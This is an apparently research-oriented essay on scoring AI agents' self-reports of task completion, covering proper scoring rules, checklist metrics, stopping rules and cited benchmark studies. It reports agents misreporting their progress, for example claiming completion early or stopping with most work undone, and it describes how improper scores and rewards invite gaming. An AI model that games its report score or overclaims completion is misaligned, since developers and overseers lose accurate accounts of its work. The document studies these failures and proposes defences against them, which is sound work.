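### Scores for probabilities

If the agent gives a probability pᵢ that each requirement is met, the mean Brier score is

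BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose the agent met R1 to R7 but not R8 to R10, and reports 0.9 for each of the first seven and 0.3 for each of the last three. Each met requirement adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each unmet one adds 0.3² = 0.09, so the score is (0.07 + 0.27)/10 = 0.034. Reporting 0.95 for everything scores (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025)/10 = 0.2725, almost all of it from the three unmet requirements. Reporting 0.7 for everything scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21.

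The sincere agent's probabilities in the previous section have a Brier score of 0.109. The 0.85 for R9 (awkward descriptions) contributes about two-thirds of that, and the 0.60 for R8 (large exports) contributes nearly all the rest. The same agent's plain checklist would score 0.2, because the Brier score of a report made up of zeros and ones is the share of statuses that are wrong. Expressing doubt about R8 and R9 therefore nearly halved the penalty.

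The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned that forecasters could improve their marks by "playing the system" and forecasting something other than what they expected. His version adds the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score used here. His example, with three rainy cases in ten, matches the export task. A constant forecast of 0.3 for rain scores 0.42 on his scale and 0.21 on the one used here.

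Squaring the error matters because the absolute error |p − y|, though easier to explain, rewards exaggeration. An agent that believes a requirement has a 90% chance of being met expects an absolute error of 0.18 if it reports 0.9, but only 0.10 if it reports 1. Under the squared error, the agent does better to report 0.9, which has an expected penalty of 0.09, than to report 1, which has an expected penalty of 0.10.

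The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability the agent gave to what happened, also avoids this problem. It is 0.18 for the 0.9-and-0.3 report, 0.61 for the constant 0.7 report and 0.93 for the 0.95 report, so it ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. But if an agent assigns a probability of 1 to an unmet requirement, the penalty is infinite, and no later report can offset it. Agents often claim completion without qualification, so the Brier score is more practical.

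Readers comparing published scores should check whether higher or lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work treats lower scores as better, while an influential earlier paper by Gneiting and Raftery treats higher scores as better.

### Comparing a report with a constant guess

A Brier score of 0.21 is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on how many requirements were met. If a share b of the requirements is met and the agent gives all of them the same probability r, its score is

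(r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The best constant report is r = b, which scores b(1 − b). That is 0.25 when half the requirements are met and 0.0475 when 95% are. In the tau2-bench conversations that Advani studied, agents completed about 82.5% of the tasks, so reporting 0.825 every time would score about 0.144 without distinguishing failed conversations from successful ones.

Skill measures the improvement over such a guess:

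skill = 1 − BS / BS of the constant guess.

A perfect report has a skill of 1, and a report that scores the same as the constant has a skill of 0. On the export task, the 0.9-and-0.3 report has a skill of 1 − 0.034/0.21 ≈ 0.84, and the 0.95 report has 1 − 0.2725/0.21 ≈ −0.30. The 0.95 report is therefore worse than one that gives no information about individual requirements. If 95% of requirements had been met, a score of 0.034 would give a skill of only 0.28.

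The constant 0.7 is an unfair reference because it uses the share of requirements met, which nobody knows until the tester has finished. Brier suggested that a forecaster with no special insight should use the long-run rate from past records. The equivalent here is the share of requirements that agents met on earlier tasks of the same kind. If that share was 80%, the reference would score 0.22 on the export task, and the skill would hardly change. Using a past rate also avoids dividing by zero when every requirement is met.

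Skill is useful for readers, but it is a bad target for the agent. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores can reward dishonest forecasts even when the underlying score does not. Suppose a scorer calculates skill separately for each requirement, with 0.7 as the reference. The reference's penalty is 0.09 if the requirement is met and 0.49 if it is not, so dividing by it makes errors on met requirements count more than five times as much as equal errors on unmet ones. An agent that believes the chance is 0.7 has an expected skill of 0 if it reports 0.7. If it reports 0.93 instead, its expected skill rises to 0.43.

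The distortion becomes negligible when the scorer adds up the Brier scores over many independent forecasts before dividing. Subtracting the agent's score from the constant's score avoids the distortion. The difference, here 0.21 − 0.034 = 0.176, still measures the improvement, and the agent's best report stays the same because the constant's score doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

The scorer also has to choose how to average over tasks of different lengths. If an agent gets all four statuses right on a short task and six of fifteen right on a long one, the average of the two accuracies is 70%, but the pooled accuracy over all 19 statuses is 53%. Averaging by task is better for judging how reliable a typical report is, and pooling is better for judging how reliable individual claims are.

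### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if an agent cannot expect to do better than by reporting its true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. For one requirement, suppose the agent's true probability is q and it reports p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

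Requirements often fail together, as R3 to R6 do when the download (R2) breaks, but this doesn't affect the result. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent, so the expected mean score is

(1/n) Σ [(pᵢ − qᵢ)² + qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)].

Each pᵢ appears in only one term, so the best report is pᵢ = qᵢ for every requirement, however the requirements are connected. Gneiting and Raftery state the general result that a sum of strictly proper scores is strictly proper. This still holds with fixed weights. A developer who cares most about large exports can count R8 three times, as long as they choose the weight before seeing the report.

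Dependence between requirements makes the scores noisier. Suppose each of ten requirements has a 90% chance of being met and the agent reports 0.9 for all of them. Its expected score is 0.09 whether or not the requirements are independent. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.08. If they all succeed or fail together, the score is 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A tester would then need ten times as many tasks to measure the agent's reporting with the same precision.

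The developer also can't tell from the individual probabilities whether failures cluster. Ten reports of 0.9 are compatible with a 35% chance that the whole feature works if the requirements are independent, and with a 90% chance if they are always met or missed together. The task setter can add an eleventh question, "What is the probability that all ten are met?", and give the answer its own Brier score. The total is still a sum of strictly proper scores, so answering all eleven questions honestly still gives the best expected score.

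The most important limit on these results is that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that its work will pass the check, which may differ from the probability that the work meets the requirement. Zhang, Bai and colleagues' verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. If an outcome record came from checks that strict, an agent certain that its work was correct would get its best expected score by reporting 0.45.

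Leaving out undetermined requirements can cause a similar bias. Suppose R8 has a 60% chance of being met, and the timing test always gives a verdict if the export works but crashes half the time if it doesn't. Of every ten attempts, the tester would record six as met and two as unmet, with no verdict on the other two. The best-scoring report is then 0.75, although the actual chance is 0.6. A scorer can exclude undetermined items without this bias only if the chance of getting a verdict doesn't depend on whether the requirement is met.

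Pass marks reward an agent for misstating its confidence. If an agent passes only when its squared error on a requirement is below 0.01, an agent that believes the chance is 0.6 never passes by reporting 0.6, but expects to pass 60% of the time by reporting 1. Averaging only over the requirements the agent mentions also rewards misleading reports, because the agent can improve its average by leaving out the ones it is unsure about.

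### Scores that call for different reports

On a checklist, the agent must either tick a requirement or leave it blank, however sure it is, and which ticks are best depends on how the report is scored. Take two requirements from the export task, the download (R2) and the month filter (R6), which cannot work without the download. Suppose the agent believes there is a 40% chance that neither works, a 30% chance that only the download works and a 30% chance that both work. It therefore gives the download a 60% chance of being met and the filter a 30% chance. The table gives the expected score for each possible report.

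| Report | Per-item accuracy | Exact match | F1 on unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download met, filter unmet | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Neither met | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both met | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Download unmet, filter met | 0.35 | 0 | 0.27 |

Under per-item accuracy, the agent should report the download as met and the filter as unmet, because each status is more likely than its opposite. Under exact match, it should report both as unmet, even though it believes the download probably works, because that is the most likely combination. Anyone comparing two agents on exact match might conclude that one of them underclaims, when it has given the best answer for that score.

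*On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) calls a score such as per-item accuracy decomposable because it splits into a separate score for each item. To choose the best report under a decomposable score, an agent only needs the probability that each item was completed. Under exact match, it may need the probability of every combination of completed and uncompleted items, which takes 1,023 numbers for ten items.

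The same report has the highest expected score on both accuracy and exact match if the requirements are independent. This is also true if one combination of statuses has a probability above one half, since each status in it must then be more likely than its opposite. Exact match gives a report with one wrong status the same score as a report with ten. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) introduces a family of scores intended to overcome the disadvantages of both measures. For completion reports, it may be simpler to publish both accuracy and the share of wholly correct reports.

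### What F1 and the fraction complete leave out

F1 is a popular summary because it ignores the many requirements that were met without trouble. But an agent cannot find its best report under F1 from the item probabilities alone, as Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013) show in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*. Their example has four items, which here can be four possible gaps in the export feature: a missing guide page (50% likely), a fault with line breaks (20%), a fault with large exports (20%) and a faulty login check (10%).

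In the first case, it is certain that exactly one of these gaps exists. Flagging only the guide page has an expected F1 of 0.5, and no other report does better. In the second case, there is a 50% chance that there are no gaps, and otherwise the guide page is missing together with exactly one of the others. Each of the four gaps is as likely as in the first case, but flagging only the guide page now has an expected F1 of 0.33. The best report flags nothing and has an expected F1 of 0.5, because Waegeman and colleagues define F1 as 1 when there are no gaps and the report flags none.

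This happens because the denominator of F1 includes the total number of gaps, so the credit for finding the missing guide page depends on how many other things went wrong. Waegeman and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't need the probability of every combination of gaps either. For n items, n² + 1 probabilities are enough, which is 101 for ten requirements. These are the probability of each gap occurring together with each possible total, plus the probability that there are no gaps.

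An agent that aims for a different score can do badly on F1. On a task with more than two items, the report with the best expected accuracy can have an expected F1 up to 0.5 below the best possible. For the report most likely to be exactly right, the gap can reach 0.87 on a task with ten items. These are worst cases over all the beliefs an agent could hold, so typical losses will be smaller. Still, F1 seems better suited to measuring how well a detector finds errors across a large collection than to scoring one agent's report on one task. For example, if all ten requirements are met, a single false alarm lowers F1 from 1 to 0 but accuracy only from 100% to 90%.

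A fraction complete has a different limitation. Suppose the agent reports a fraction a, and the true fraction met is T. The expected squared error is

(a − E[T])² + Var(T),

where E[T] is the agent's expected fraction and Var(T) is its variance. The best answer is a = E[T], which is the average of the item probabilities. An agent certain that exactly seven requirements are met should report 70%. So should an agent that thinks there is a 70% chance that all ten are met and a 30% chance that none are. The developer would want to know which it is, but squared error gives the same best answer for both. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, a score based on the squared distance to the mean is proper but not strictly proper, because many different beliefs lead to the same answer.

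Asking the agent to add a margin of error doesn't necessarily help. Gneiting and Raftery show that if the score is the squared error plus the stated variance, the best forecast states no uncertainty. A better method is to ask for the probability that at least one requirement is met, at least two, and so on up to ten, and then average the ten Brier scores. This is a version of the continuous ranked probability score. On the export task, the agent that was certain of seven would score 0, and the all-or-nothing agent, which would answer 0.7 every time, would score 0.21. These forecasts still would not identify the missing guide page, so the method can supplement scores for individual requirements but not replace them.

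### When to claim "met" and when to write "not checked"

Many developers would rather have one unnecessary check than one false assurance. A simple way to reflect this is to give +1 for a true "met", −c for a false one and 0 for anything else. If the agent believes that the requirement has probability q of being met, claiming "met" has an expected score of

q − c(1 − q).

Claiming a part has a positive expected score only when q > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the agent should claim any part it more likely than not completed. The threshold rises to 75% with c = 3, 90% with c = 9 and 95% with c = 19.

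With c = 1, the sincere agent in the previous section would claim everything except the guide page, including R8 at 0.60 and R9 at 0.85. With c = 3, it would drop R8. With c = 9, it would also drop R9 and claim exactly the seven requirements that are met.

Under this rule, the score depends on how much work the agent completed as well as how accurately it reported that work. An agent that reports perfectly earns 7 if it met seven requirements but only 2 if it met two. Subtracting one point for every requirement met fixes this without changing the thresholds, because the report doesn't affect how many points are subtracted. The agent then loses c points for each overclaim and 1 point for each underclaim, and a perfect report scores 0 however much work is unfinished.

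On the export task, "all met" gets a penalty of 9 when c = 3 and 3 when c = 1, while "all unmet" gets 7 in both cases. The order changes at c = 7/3, where the threshold c/(1 + c) equals 0.7, the share of requirements met. A harsh penalty for overclaims can therefore give "all unmet" a lower total penalty than "all met". This may be right for a security audit, but c should be based on an estimate of how much each kind of error harms the developer.

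The Brier score averages over these thresholds. Suppose each reader trusts that a requirement is met if its reported probability p is above the reader's own threshold t, and rechecks it otherwise. Trusting an unmet requirement gives a loss of t, and rechecking a met one gives a loss of 1 − t. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is p²/2 for an unmet requirement and (1 − p)²/2 for a met one, which is half the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery describe this correspondence, in which the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight and the logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Probabilities are therefore useful when different readers will rely on the same report, while a checklist with a fixed c suits one known reader.

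A "not checked" status needs its own score. Suppose a correct status earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "not checked" earns v. If the agent gives probability q to the requirement being met, its expected score is q for "met", 1 − q for "unmet" and v for "not checked". It should therefore write "not checked" only when q lies between 1 − v and v, which is impossible if v is below one half. With v = 0.7, the sincere agent would write "not checked" for R8, where q is 0.60, and keep "met" for R9. With v = 0.9, it would write "not checked" for both.

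A high v also makes checking less worthwhile. An agent that runs a decisive test can be sure of scoring 1, so the test raises its expected score by 1 − max(q, 1 − q, v). For R8, that is 0.3 when v = 0.7 and 0.1 when v = 0.9. An agent that can score 0.9 by admitting it didn't try has little reason to put in the effort of timing a large export.

The overclaim penalty and the third status can go together. If "not checked" costs d, an underclaim costs 1 and an overclaim costs c, the agent should write "not checked" when

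d < q < 1 − d/c.

With c = 3 and d = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 0.83, which includes R8 but not R9. With c = 9, it extends to 0.94 and includes both R9 and the month filter (R6), which is at 0.93.

These formulas treat "not checked" as a statement about the agent's confidence, but the previous section defined it as a statement about the agent's evidence. Under most of these rules, an agent that has run no test but is 95% confident should write "met", even though "not checked" would correctly describe its evidence. A task setter who wants the status to describe evidence can look in the log for a relevant test and score that separately, or ask the agent for both a probability and a list of tests.

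### Three reports on the same work

Yang and colleagues propose testing whether an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report on the same work receive equal task credit and different report scores. They have not run this test themselves.

In the export task, the overstated report marks all ten requirements as complete, and the faithful one marks R1 to R7. The over-hedged report marks only R1 to R4, so it correctly leaves out the three unmet requirements but also leaves out the totals, the month filter and the login check, which were completed. For the Brier score, each report gives a probability of 0.9 to the requirements it marks as complete and 0.3 to the others. In the penalty row, each overclaim has a penalty of 3 and each underclaim a penalty of 1.

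| Measure | Overstated | Faithful | Over-hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task credit | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of "met" claims that are true | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Per-item accuracy | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| F1 on unmet | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Penalty (lower is better) | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.178 |

The share of true "met" claims fails the test because it gives the over-hedged report the same perfect score as the faithful one. Exact match and per-item accuracy both score the faithful report highest but give the other two the same score. The tie in accuracy is a coincidence, since both reports contain three errors, and a second task would probably break it. Exact match will tie any two reports that each contain an error. F1, the penalty and the Brier score give all three reports different scores here.

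How much each kind of error harms the developer determines how far apart the overstated and over-hedged reports should score, and even which should rank higher. With a penalty of 1 for each kind of error, both reports would score 3.

Task credit is equal in the table because it comes from the outcome record. It might differ if a judge decides the credit after reading the closing message. To check, the evaluator can give the judge the same files and log three times, with a different message each time. Any difference in credit would then come from the message. The three messages should be similar in length and tone, or the report scorer may appear to pass the test when it is only reacting to style.

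The test needs partly completed work, because a report can't be overstated when every requirement is met or over-hedged when none is. It also makes sense to repeat the test on tasks with different shares of requirements met, since a score can separate the reports at 70% and fail to do so at 50%.

For prose reports, it helps to add a fourth version that leaves things out, such as the earlier closing message that mentions only the button, the CSV download and the month filter. This message gets full marks if the score is the share of its claims that are true. It gets three out of ten if the scorer counts each unmentioned requirement as a missing status. If the message also says that the feature is finished, the scorer can reasonably count the unmentioned requirements as met, and the message then gets seven out of ten with three overclaims. The scorer has to choose between these readings before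 looking at any reports.

Yang and colleagues include the over-hedged report because a score that rewards only the absence of false claims favours reports that leave things out. In their tooltip case, deleting the whole sentence would remove the false claim about the chart button, but the developer would no longer know that the other six places were done. An accurate correction would say that the six places were done and flag the button.

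## Progress reports during the work and the decision to stop

The reports discussed so far come after the work, but in many agent programs the report also determines when the work ends. If the agent on the export task reports "complete" before writing the guide page, the program closes the session and the page stays unwritten.

### Programs that stop when the model says so

An agent works in a loop in which a program called the runtime gives the model its context, the model calls a tool, and the runtime returns the result. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks determine when to end this loop. In 13 of them, the runtime acts on a signal from the model. Some runtimes search the model's text for an agreed phrase, some stop when the model replies without calling a tool, and some stop when it calls a special "finish" tool. In three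 others, the runtime stops based on its own records or counters, and the documentation for the last didn't make the method clear. They chose the frameworks for coverage and not at random, so 13 of 17 isn't an estimate of market share.

If a run ends whenever the model writes a message without calling a tool, any such message is treated as a claim of completion. OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, marks these runs "finished", even though it also has a "stuck" status.

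In one run on tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent had to raise a phone's connection speed to at least 200 Mbps. The model called its finish tool when the speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the runtime ended the run.

### A stage tag on every reply

Wang and colleagues tested whether models can report their progress throughout a task. They added one instruction to tau2-bench's telecom tasks, which told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

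- NEEDS_INFO: the agent is still gathering information.
- READY: the agent is about to act, but nothing has changed yet.
- POST_OBS: something has changed, but the task is unfinished.
- COMPLETED: nothing remains to be done.

To find the true stage, they replayed the conversation up to each message in a fresh copy of the simulated system and read the system's state before looking at the tag. If a setting had changed but the phone still didn't work, the true stage was POST_OBS. A task counted as complete when the benchmark's own conditions held. In the 20 tasks that end with a transfer to a human, the agent must also have made the transfer. The system's state is the same for NEEDS_INFO and READY, so either tag counted as correct before the first change.

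The tags say much less than a checklist. On the export task, POST_OBS would be correct with one requirement met and with nine.

Of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, four tagged at most 10.1% of the messages that needed a tag, while the other seven tagged at least 93.2%. The table shows how often those seven named the right stage.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
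|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

Among the four OpenAI models, newer ones were more accurate mid-task and less accurate at the end. Their reasoning settings also differed, so the trend may not come from the models alone. Claude Opus 5, which Wang and colleagues scored on 106 tasks, resembles the newest of these models, with 94.7% accuracy mid-task and 63.6% after completion.

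Most of the mid-task errors were underclaims. In the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage the task had already passed, such as READY after the agent had changed a setting. The rest were COMPLETED tags given too early, an error that would end the work. Errors also clustered within runs. In 67% of GPT-4.1's runs with at least two mid-task reports, every such report was wrong, so averaging several reports from one run would not help much.

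When Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 gave a wrong tag after completion, it always named an earlier stage. Two situations account for most of Astra's errors. It never reported COMPLETED after transferring a customer to a human (0 of 18 messages), perhaps because the customer's problem was still unsolved, or before the customer had said something like "it works now" (0 of 42). It was right on 65 of the other 75 messages (87%). Wang and colleagues detected the customer's confirmation by keywords and don't claim that it caused the difference. Still, an agent that waits for the customer may be correctly reporting the evidence it has, since it cannot see the state that the replay reads. Scoring against the outcome record counts this as an underclaim, and a program that waits for COMPLETED would keep the session open.

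### Missing, malformed and wrong reports

Astra's scores in the table come from a second reading of its replies. It had wrapped every reply in JSON, and the parser required the tag in a fixed place, so it found no valid reports and the strict score was 0% at every stage. Wang and colleagues publish both readings and count missing, malformed and wrong reports separately. A single accuracy figure of 0% would have suggested that all of Astra's reports were wrong, although its mid-task reports were all correct. However, a runtime that looked for the tag could not have used any of them.

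In tau2-bench conversations, when the agent reports its progress depends on how the dialogue unfolds, so the researchers also built StageIF, a set of twelve scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the move, when the agent should say what comes next and tag the task as unfinished. The agent can fail by calling the notification tool without reporting, leaving out the tag, writing a malformed tag, or writing a valid but wrong one. The earlier turns are fixed, so every model gets the same situation and the correct answer is known before it replies.

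Six of the seven models in the main test reported significantly less reliably before the end of the task than at the end, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B followed the reporting rule 97.9% of the time when the task was finished and 2.9% of the time after one step. Most failures were missing tags or tool calls in place of a report. Wrong tags were a minor cause, unlike on tau2-bench, and made up 13.6% of outcomes after the first step and under 2% elsewhere.

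Those tool calls are hard to interpret. An agent that notifies the participants without first reporting has still done what the user wanted. Even when no tag was requested, two models wrote a message at only about half of the intermediate checkpoints, and the reporting rule lowered that share by 10 to 16 percentage points. StageIF's low scores therefore show that a runtime can't depend on receiving the report, but they are weaker evidence that the model misjudged its progress.

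### Changes that did not fix the reports

Wang and colleagues tried several remedies on StageIF. Based on the confidence intervals, telling the model the true stage could have closed at most a sixth of the gap in the six models where the gap was significant. A reminder at the end of the conversation reduced missing reports from 25.4% to 16.6% at the two checkpoints where an action was available or had just happened, but the rate of tool calls in place of reports stayed at about 49%. Switching on extended reasoning in four models changed their intermediate scores by −12.5 to +7.5 points, while the gaps were 52 to 88 points.

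The models followed a simpler rule, which required one marker in the final reply and none before it, 99% of the time. Under the rule that called for a tag throughout, they complied 43.7% of the time at the intermediate checkpoints.

Asking again helped with missing reports but not with wrong ones. When a reply lacked a tag, the researchers asked the model separately which stage the task had reached, and it answered correctly 98% of the time. In another sample, six models had claimed COMPLETED while a step remained, and they repeated that wrong answer to all 820 follow-up questions. When the researchers deleted the earlier wrong tag from the conversation, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time.

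A change in circumstances can also alter an agent's report even when its progress is the same. When the researchers removed the tool for an unfinished step and told the agent that another system would handle the step, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The agent may have meant that it had nothing left to do, but a runtime acting on the report would have ended an unfinished task.

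### How much remained when agents stopped

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents leave undone when they decide to stop. Five models attempted 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, including logistics, finance and manufacturing. Larger tasks add work that depends on earlier steps, and the tool calls and results in a reference solution range from under 64,000 tokens to about a million. Each agent could make as many tool calls as the reference solution, plus half the number that solution used for business operations. The average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest.

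The table covers failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer. It shows how many of them ended with under a quarter of the goals met and over half of the tool calls unused.

| Task size (tokens) | Failed final answers | Little done and most of the allowance left |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 206 | 5 (2.4%) |
| 128K | 406 | 21 (5.2%) |
| 256K | 518 | 79 (15.3%) |
| 512K | 609 | 191 (31.4%) |
| 1M | 706 | 381 (54.0%) |

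On the largest tasks, these 381 runs were more than a third of all runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped earliest. When its final answer failed, it had a median of 18.1% of the allowance left on the smallest tasks and 96.1% on the largest.

After each final submission, the agent was asked whether it was sure and had to submit again to confirm. The instructions also required it to report accurately what remained unfinished. Most of the work was left undone, but Liu and colleagues scored the final state of each business and not the closing messages, so some of these agents may have stopped early and admitted it.

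*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software, with a 90-minute limit. A program checks each task's subtasks at the end, and the score is their weighted average. Of the 782 runs, 50 scored at least 0.95, 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05.

Time was often the constraint. MiniMax M3 averaged the full 90 minutes per task, while the three strongest models averaged 71 to 75 minutes, so they must have ended some runs before the limit. Li and colleagues attribute failures both to running out of time and to stopping early without checking the work properly. A list of failed checks would probably have helped most in the 90 near misses, because little remained to be fixed.

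### Evidence before the agent may stop

One remedy is to reject an agent's claim that it has completed a task unless the agent can prove it. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls this evidence-carrying termination. Before the run, somebody writes a contract that lists the answers the task requires, what each must cover, and which calculations the agent may use. During the run, the system keeps a ledger with a receipt for each tool call. To stop, the agent has to submit a certificate that identifies the task and the current ledger. For every required answer, the certificate gives a value, the receipts that support it, and the calculation that derives the value from those receipts.

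An ordinary program then checks the certificate. It rejects the request if an answer is missing, if a receipt doesn't exist or records a failed call, or if the evidence concerns the wrong item or dates. It also repeats the calculation. In the export task, the agent might certify R5 by citing the call that read the exported file and stating the sum of the amounts in it. The program would add the amounts again. If the agent had cited an export for a different month, the date check would fail. When the program rejects a request, the agent receives the reasons and continues working.

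Liu tested the method on small synthetic data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. Each method ran three times on each of 24 tasks from a point where the work was complete, and three times from a point where it was incomplete but fixable. The main analysis excludes two tasks that tested a different question, so each method had 66 runs from each starting point. The main baseline was a controller that uses simple rules to judge whether the agent is finished.

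| Method | Stopped without support, from incomplete work | Refused to stop, from complete work | Supported completions, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |
| Comparison controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model reading the full log | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |

Evidence-carrying termination averaged 0.90 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.34 more seconds per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. These increases are small in absolute terms, but the number of turns nearly doubled, from 1.09 to 1.99.

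Completion hardly improved, however. Neither method refused to stop when the work was complete, so the 66 runs that started with complete work account for 66 of the completions in each row. That leaves 31 completions from incomplete work with certificates and 26 with the controller. The certificates prevented all 40 unsupported stops, but only about five more runs finished the task. The rest ended without a claim of completion, which still helps readers because they no longer receive a false "complete".

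Liu notes that the method checks whether the ledger supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the contract omitted the guide page, the agent could stop without writing one. The tasks also suit the method because a program can recalculate their answers, whereas recalculation couldn't show that a guide page is clear.

### Preventing early stops does not finish the work

Wang and colleagues found a similar limit when they ran agents under different stopping rules. Eight models attempted twelve scripted two-step tasks, six times each, and a simulated environment recorded whether both steps had taken effect.

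| Who decides | Tasks completed | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stage tag | 40.8% | 33.3% stalled, 22.7% ended on a missing tag |
| Absence of a tool call | 53.8% | 45.5% stalled |
| The runtime, from the environment's state | 40.8% | 59.0% stalled |
| The runtime, with permission to use default values | 81.1% | 18.6% stalled |

A run stalled when the agent handed the conversation back to a user who had nothing to add. Under the first rule, a false COMPLETED ended only 1.6% of runs, far fewer than a missing tag did. When the runtime took over the decision to stop, neither kind of early ending was possible, yet success stayed at 40.8% because the agents kept asking questions. Success doubled once the runtime's message also told the agent to use default values and carry on. These results compare whole configurations, since the instructions differed as well as the stopping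 rule, but they show that an agent that can't stop early may still not know how to continue.

### Running the export task as a loop

A better loop would check the work each time the agent reports and return only the requirements that are still unmet, with the evidence. Suppose the export agent first reports R1 to R9 as met and R10 as unmet. The controller, the part of the runtime that decides whether to stop, runs all ten checks against the frozen list.

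| Round | Agent's report | Checks find unmet | Controller's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1–R9 met, R10 unmet | R8, R9, R10 | Returns the three items: the export took two minutes, a line break split a row, the guide has no page |
| 2 | All met | R5 | Returns one item: the amounts no longer add up to the total |
| 3 | All met | None | Stops |

In round 2 the agent broke R5 by rounding the amounts, as in the earlier example. The controller therefore has to check all ten items every time, even though it returns only the failures. If it had rechecked only R8, R9 and R10, it would have stopped after round 2 with a wrong total.

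Items returned to the agent should include what the check observed. In SkillHorizon, agents stopped early even after a prompt asked whether they were sure, and in Wang and colleagues' follow-up, a bare question about the stage changed none of the false answers. An observation such as "A line break in the description produced two rows" gives the agent something to act on.

The loop also needs a limit on rounds. In SkillHorizon, after a goal failed one of the environment's checks, agents met it within three further checks 84.4% of the time on the smallest tasks and 69.6% on the largest. Allowing seven further checks raised these rates only to 87.9% and 73.0%. Three or four attempts per item therefore seems a sensible default. When the loop reaches its limit, the controller should return the list of unmet items, not the agent's last message.

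If the controller returns the exact failure, the agent can make that test pass without meeting the requirement, for instance by handling only the description that the controller quoted. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench puts most of its marks on hidden cases for this reason. A tester can likewise return one failing description and score R9 on several hidden ones.

### What each mistake costs in the loop

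Suppose, using invented prices, that another round of work on one item costs $2, a check costs $0.50, and an unnoticed gap costs the developer $60 more than fixing it in the loop would have. The cost of each error in the report then depends on what the controller does with the report.

If the agent's report alone determines whether work on an item stops, a false "met" removes the item from the list for good and costs $60, while a false "unmet" sends the agent back to finished work and costs $2. The false "met" is 30 times as expensive, so c = 30 in the threshold c/(1 + c) from the previous section, and the agent should claim an item only when it is at least 97% confident.

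Now suppose the controller checks every item that the agent marks as met and returns the others unchecked. If the check is reliable, a false "met" costs only the wasted check, $0.50, because the item goes back to the agent anyway. A false "unmet" still costs $2, so the agent should now mark as met any item that it believes has more than a 20% chance of being met.

Real checks miss some faults. If a check misses one in ten, a false "met" costs 0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $60 = $6.45 on average, and the threshold rises to 76%. If the misses are random, as they may be with a judge, repeated attempts increase the risk. An unmet item that the agent claims in three successive rounds has a 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% chance of passing at least once. Coded checks return the same result each time, so repeated claims don't add to the risk.

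A check that is too strict sends finished work back to the agent. With verifiers as strict as those that Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried on Terminal-Bench, this would often continue until the loop reached its limit. Each unnecessary round also gives the agent another chance to break something, as it did with R5. If the loop relies only on the agent's report to decide when to stop, an agent that is reluctant to write COMPLETED causes the same unnecessary rounds.

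If the controller checks all ten items whatever the agent reports, a false "unmet" does almost no harm, because the controller will find that the item is met and won't send it back. The report then matters mainly for requirements with no good check, such as whether the guide is clear, and for choosing which resource-intensive checks to run first.

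## Using the report score as a training reward

The report score can also be part of the reward in reinforcement learning, so that agents learn to report accurately. But agents then also learn to exploit weaknesses in the score. An agent might get a higher reward by attempting less of the task, making claims that the checks can't refute, or writing what a judge likes to read.

### Adding the two scores

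The simplest combined reward is

reward = T + wS,

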